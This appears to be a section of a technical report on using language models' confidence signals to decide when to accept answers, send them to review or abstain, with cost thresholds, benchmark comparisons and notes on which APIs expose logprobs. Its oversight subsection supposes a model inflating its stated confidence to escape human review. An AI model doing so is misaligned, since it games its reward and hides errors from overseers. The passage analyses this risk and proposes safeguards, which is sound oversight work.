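Even a perfect match wouldn't rule out a hidden sense of confidence, because the model could express that confidence in both the trace and the percentage. DeepSeek's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.66 on fact retrieval without any reasoning, so it had some information before it wrote a trace. Kumaran and colleagues' experiments on Gemma's activations also point to an internal source of confidence. Podolak and Verma's results fit a more modest claim, that DeepSeek expresses its doubts much better after writing out the alternatives.

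## Choosing a channel for deployment and oversight

A program that receives an answer and a confidence score can accept the answer, send it to a person for review, or withhold it. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right, how much harm an error or a missing answer would do, and how much work a review takes.

### A threshold from costs

Let $q$ be the probability that the answer is right, $E$ the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and $R$ the cost of a review that catches every error. Accepting the answer has an expected loss of $(1-q)E$, so it is cheaper than review when

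$$q > 1 - \frac{R}{E}$$

If reviewing an answer carries a loss of 1 and accepting a wrong answer carries a loss of 10, the program should accept answers whose probability of being correct is above 0.9. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 95% on answers that are right 85% of the time. The program accepts them at an expected loss of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 each, which is more than the loss of 1 from reviewing them.

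Underconfidence does less harm. A needless review increases the loss by at most 1, while accepting an answer that is certainly wrong increases it by 9. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) tested a model with an average confidence of 0.553 and an accuracy of 0.767, and found it underconfident in every occupied bin. Such a score sends too many answers to review but doesn't hide errors. The documentation released with the model had suggested that it was overconfident, so users need to measure the direction of the error themselves.

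Abstaining can make sense when reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 10, a missing answer 2, and a review 1, and the reviewer misses one error in five. If an answer is correct with probability $q$, sending it to review has an expected loss of $1 + 2(1-q)$. The program should therefore accept answers when $q$ is above 0.875, send them to the reviewer when $q$ is between 0.5 and 0.875, and abstain when $q$ is below 0.5.

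### Comparing the channels

The table draws on the evidence in earlier sections.

| | Answer probability | Sampling agreement | P(True) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Token probabilities | Repeated replies that can vary | Token probabilities | Text only |
| Extra cost | Almost none | One full reply per sample | One short request | A few tokens |
| Resolution | Fine | Steps of 0.1 with ten samples | Fine | Three values can cover most replies |
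| Ranking | Best under the prompt that produced the answer | Good, except on errors the model repeats | Uneven, but better than agreement on repeated errors | From near chance to good, depending on model and prompt |
| Sensitivity to prompts | High (scoring context) | Depends on temperature and on how answers are matched | Depends on whose turn contains the answer | High (wording of the request, scale) |
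| After reasoning | Close to 1 for right and wrong answers | Usually improves, but costs far more | Mixed | Ranking can improve, overconfidence remains |

Hedges also need only the model's text, but a program needs a judge model to score them, and the accuracy of answers with the same hedge varies between sets of questions. They are therefore more useful to a reader than to an automatic rule.

### Which models expose token probabilities

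Two of the four channels in the table depend on token probabilities, which developers call logprobs. As of 25 November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprobs settings unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two provide no token probabilities. The same rule applies to temperature, so developers can't choose how varied the samples are when reasoning is on.

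Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists logprobs as a field the interface ignores. The interface allows one reply per request, and Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1. Sampling agreement can still be measured, but only at temperature 1 and with a separate request for each sample.

Google's support for token probabilities is less clear. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains how to request the probabilities of up to 20 alternatives for each token. But in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that those two models didn't return them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another user posted an error message saying that the preview version of Gemini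 3.1 Pro didn't support them, although the same request had worked until that day.

Partial access to token probabilities can also rule out some measures. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of each token they generated, but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. This is enough to compute answer probability, but not P(True) as Kadavath and colleagues define it, because P(True) compares two options. These are user reports about older models, and OpenAI may have fixed the fault since.

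Anyone who runs an open-weight model can still read every token probability. For closed reasoning models that don't expose them, losing P(True) matters more than losing answer probability, which a reasoning trace pushes close to 1 anyway. Switching reasoning off to recover the probabilities doesn't help if the model will be deployed with reasoning on.

### Stated confidence in recent models

For the strongest closed models, stated confidence is therefore often the only channel that takes little compute. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 15 models with 200 private four-option questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, recalling a particular word from a well-known text, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question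 three times. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, gives $a(1-a)$, the Brier score a model with accuracy $a$ would get by always stating $a$ as its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of constant $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
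| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that five models did worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses at random and always says 25%. That baseline is too strict for models that are right 55% to 83% of the time. Compared with the constant, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better, Gemini 2.5 Pro was level, Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly worse, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was far worse. The two leading models also differ more than their equal Brier scores suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 was 44% below its constant and Gemini 3.1 Pro 28% below.

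The human comparison rests on one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The four category accuracies given for this person average 66%, not the reported 70.5%, so at least one of the figures is wrong. The mix of questions may also make ranking easier than in most deployments, where the questions are more alike. A model can score well here just by recognising that a question about a kiosk is unanswerable.

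*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) audits question answering by AI agents and covers newer models. When the evidence was clean, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. With the costs above, accepting them all would cost 210 for the 21 errors, while reviewing them all would cost 123. When the evidence was buried, only 5 of 123 answers had a confidence below 90. Four of those were wrong, but so were 22 of the answers at 90 or above. Claude Fable 5 used more of the confidence scale and was close to calibrated on clean evidence.

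### When the top confidence level is reliable

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) examines each confidence level separately. The researchers removed a stretch of steps from each of 200 equational proofs and asked 24 models to fill the gap and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A program checked every step, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the results. The researchers first asked for a number between 0 and 1, but switched to five levels because the models kept giving the same few numbers.

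The confidence levels were treated as probabilities of 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95. The top level was unreliable in most models, but GPT-5.2's accuracy at that level differed from 0.95 by just 0.008, so accepting those answers would cost about 0.5 each under the example costs. Claude Opus 4.5 was off by 0.05, so its accuracy was either 0.90 or 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro was off by 0.12. Since accuracy can't exceed 1, it must have been about 0.83, which makes reviewing those answers cheaper than accepting them.

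GPT-5.2's good result doesn't carry over to other tasks. In Dai and Wang's tests, the answers it gave with 95% confidence were right only 85% of the time. Its lower confidence levels on the proofs were also wrong, by up to 0.5. These errors partly depend on the probability that Arkoudas and Batzoglou chose for each level. They treated level 4 as 75%, for example, but no model stated that. Someone deploying the model can skip the conversion and measure the accuracy at each level.

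A refusal doesn't guarantee caution either. DeepSeek-V3 wrongly declared more than 150 of the gaps impossible to fill, with a median confidence of 4. Its explanations sometimes cited the difficulty of the problem as the reason.

### Turning confidence into abstention

*I-CALM* tries to have the model decide whether to answer or abstain. The prompt asks for an answer and a confidence, states payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", and adds five principles about honesty and evidence. When a model abstains, *I-CALM* forces it to guess, which shows whether the answer it withheld was right or wrong.

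The summary measure $J$ is the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. Abstaining at random gives 0 and perfect abstention gives 1. The table compares the prompt with a plain stated-confidence threshold on PopQA, with both methods answering the same share of questions.

| Model | Share answered | Errors among answers, threshold | Errors among answers, *I-CALM* | $J$, threshold | $J$, *I-CALM* |
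|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 32.3% | 35.5% | 0.482 | 0.444 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 33.0% | 32.2% | 0.328 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 57.1% | 51.5% | 0.275 | 0.490 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 28.7% in $J$. This is the mean of three percentage changes, −8%, +16% and +78%, so most of the improvement comes from the oldest and smallest model. For GPT-5 mini, the plain threshold did better.

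The payoffs also don't work as a threshold. A model that maximised its expected payoff would answer when $q - (1-q) > 0.4$, that is, when $q > 0.7$. If the penalty for a wrong answer rises to −100, the threshold rises to 0.994. In a version without the principles, GPT-5 mini withheld 48.1% of its wrong answers with the small penalty and 47.4% with the large one. When the payoff for abstaining was +40, it should never have answered, but it still gave 68% of its right answers. Announcing a reward for abstaining does make models more cautious, but it doesn't make them adjust to the size of the penalty for an error. The program that receives the answer should therefore calculate the expected payoff.

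This prompt would also not be good enough under the example costs. Accepting GPT-5 mini's errors and reviewing its withheld answers would cost about 2.4 per question, while sending every question to a person would cost 1.

### Fitting the threshold and refitting it

A developer can choose a threshold without a calibrated score. They can run the exact prompt planned for deployment on labelled questions from the intended use, add up the costs of errors and reviews at each possible threshold, and keep the threshold with the lowest total. This works with any channel that ranks answers well, and the developer can also see when no threshold costs less than reviewing everything.

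Labels are the main expense. To be 95% sure that fewer than 10% of accepted answers are wrong, a developer who tests one threshold needs at least 29 accepted answers with no errors, because $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$. Trying ten thresholds and keeping the best makes a lucky result more likely. A Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the allowed 5% by ten, which raises the minimum to 51. *I-CALM* includes a rule with a similar correction. This kind of guarantee covers the average over accepted answers, so answers just above the threshold may still be wrong too often to be worth accepting.

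The threshold has to be set with the deployed prompt. Kim and Kang found that the scoring context can change a token score several-fold. Even two prompts that both leave out the request for confidence can give different results. In four of the 20 combinations of model and question set that Kim and Kang tested, switching between two such prompts changed which channel was better calibrated.

A new model needs a new threshold, even if it comes from the same developer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ECE above 0.4 on the proof gaps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ECE of 0.12. But on the questions of ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a worse Brier score than either Gemini 2.5 model. Changing the reasoning effort, which the GPT-6 interface lets an application do in the middle of a conversation, may also require a new threshold.

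Refitting brings confidence scores closer to actual accuracy but does little to improve how they rank answers. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) reports that isotonic regression halved a research assistant's ECE from 0.325 to 0.164 but lowered its AURC, which depends on the ranking, only from 0.079 to 0.076.

### Oversight when training can shape the score

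Using stated confidence to supervise a model raises an extra concern because it is text, which training can reward directly. Suppose people review only answers with a stated confidence below 90%, and training gives a higher reward to answers that pass without review. The easiest way for the model to earn that reward is to write 95% every time. Accuracy would stay the same, but reviewers would see fewer answers.

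Training can change a model's stated confidence, and RLCR, ADVICE and ConfTuner all used it to make that confidence more accurate. Arkoudas and Batzoglou think the three best-calibrated models in their test almost certainly had some training signal that tied confidence to correctness, but they give no evidence from the developers. None of these studies shows a model inflating its confidence to avoid review, but a model has an incentive to do so if review lowers its reward. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping review decisions out of the reward or by rewarding confidence with a proper scoring rule.

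Tuning also distorts token probabilities, so they aren't a neutral check on a model's stated confidence. But they are harder to change than stated confidence without affecting the answers. Outside overseers lose this check when a provider withholds the probabilities.

Random review works with any channel. If people check only low-confidence answers, they don't learn how often the high-confidence ones are wrong. Suppose a person checks 50 randomly chosen accepted answers each week and raises an alarm if six or more are wrong. If 95% of accepted answers are right, about 4% of weeks will trigger an alarm. If accuracy has dropped to 85%, about 78% of weeks will.

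### Whether combining channels helps

Combining two channels helps only if they fail on different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right 70% of the time, and that a program using either channel alone accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It sends the rest to review. If each review costs 1 and each accepted wrong answer costs 10, using one channel costs 1.25 per question, compared with 1 for reviewing everything. If the channels fail independently and the program accepts only answers that pass both, the cost falls to about 0.80. If both channels fail on the same answers, the cost stays at 1.25.

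The direct evidence is modest. Weighting sampled answers by stated confidence didn't improve GPT-4's average ranking in Xiong and colleagues' tests. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it helped only with prompts that made the model consider alternatives.

Stated confidence and token probabilities correlate only weakly, so combining them might predict correct answers better than either does alone, but the weak correlation could also come from noise in both scores. Stated confidence does add information about when a model will decline to answer, though this doesn't show that it adds information about whether the model's answers are right.

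Errors that a model repeats in every sample are the hardest to detect by combining its own scores. A check from a different model, such as the second-model probe that Tan and colleagues tested, may therefore help more than another score from the same model. The probe needs access to the second model's activations and must be trained on labelled answers. Any combination should beat the best single channel on the same labelled questions to justify the extra work.
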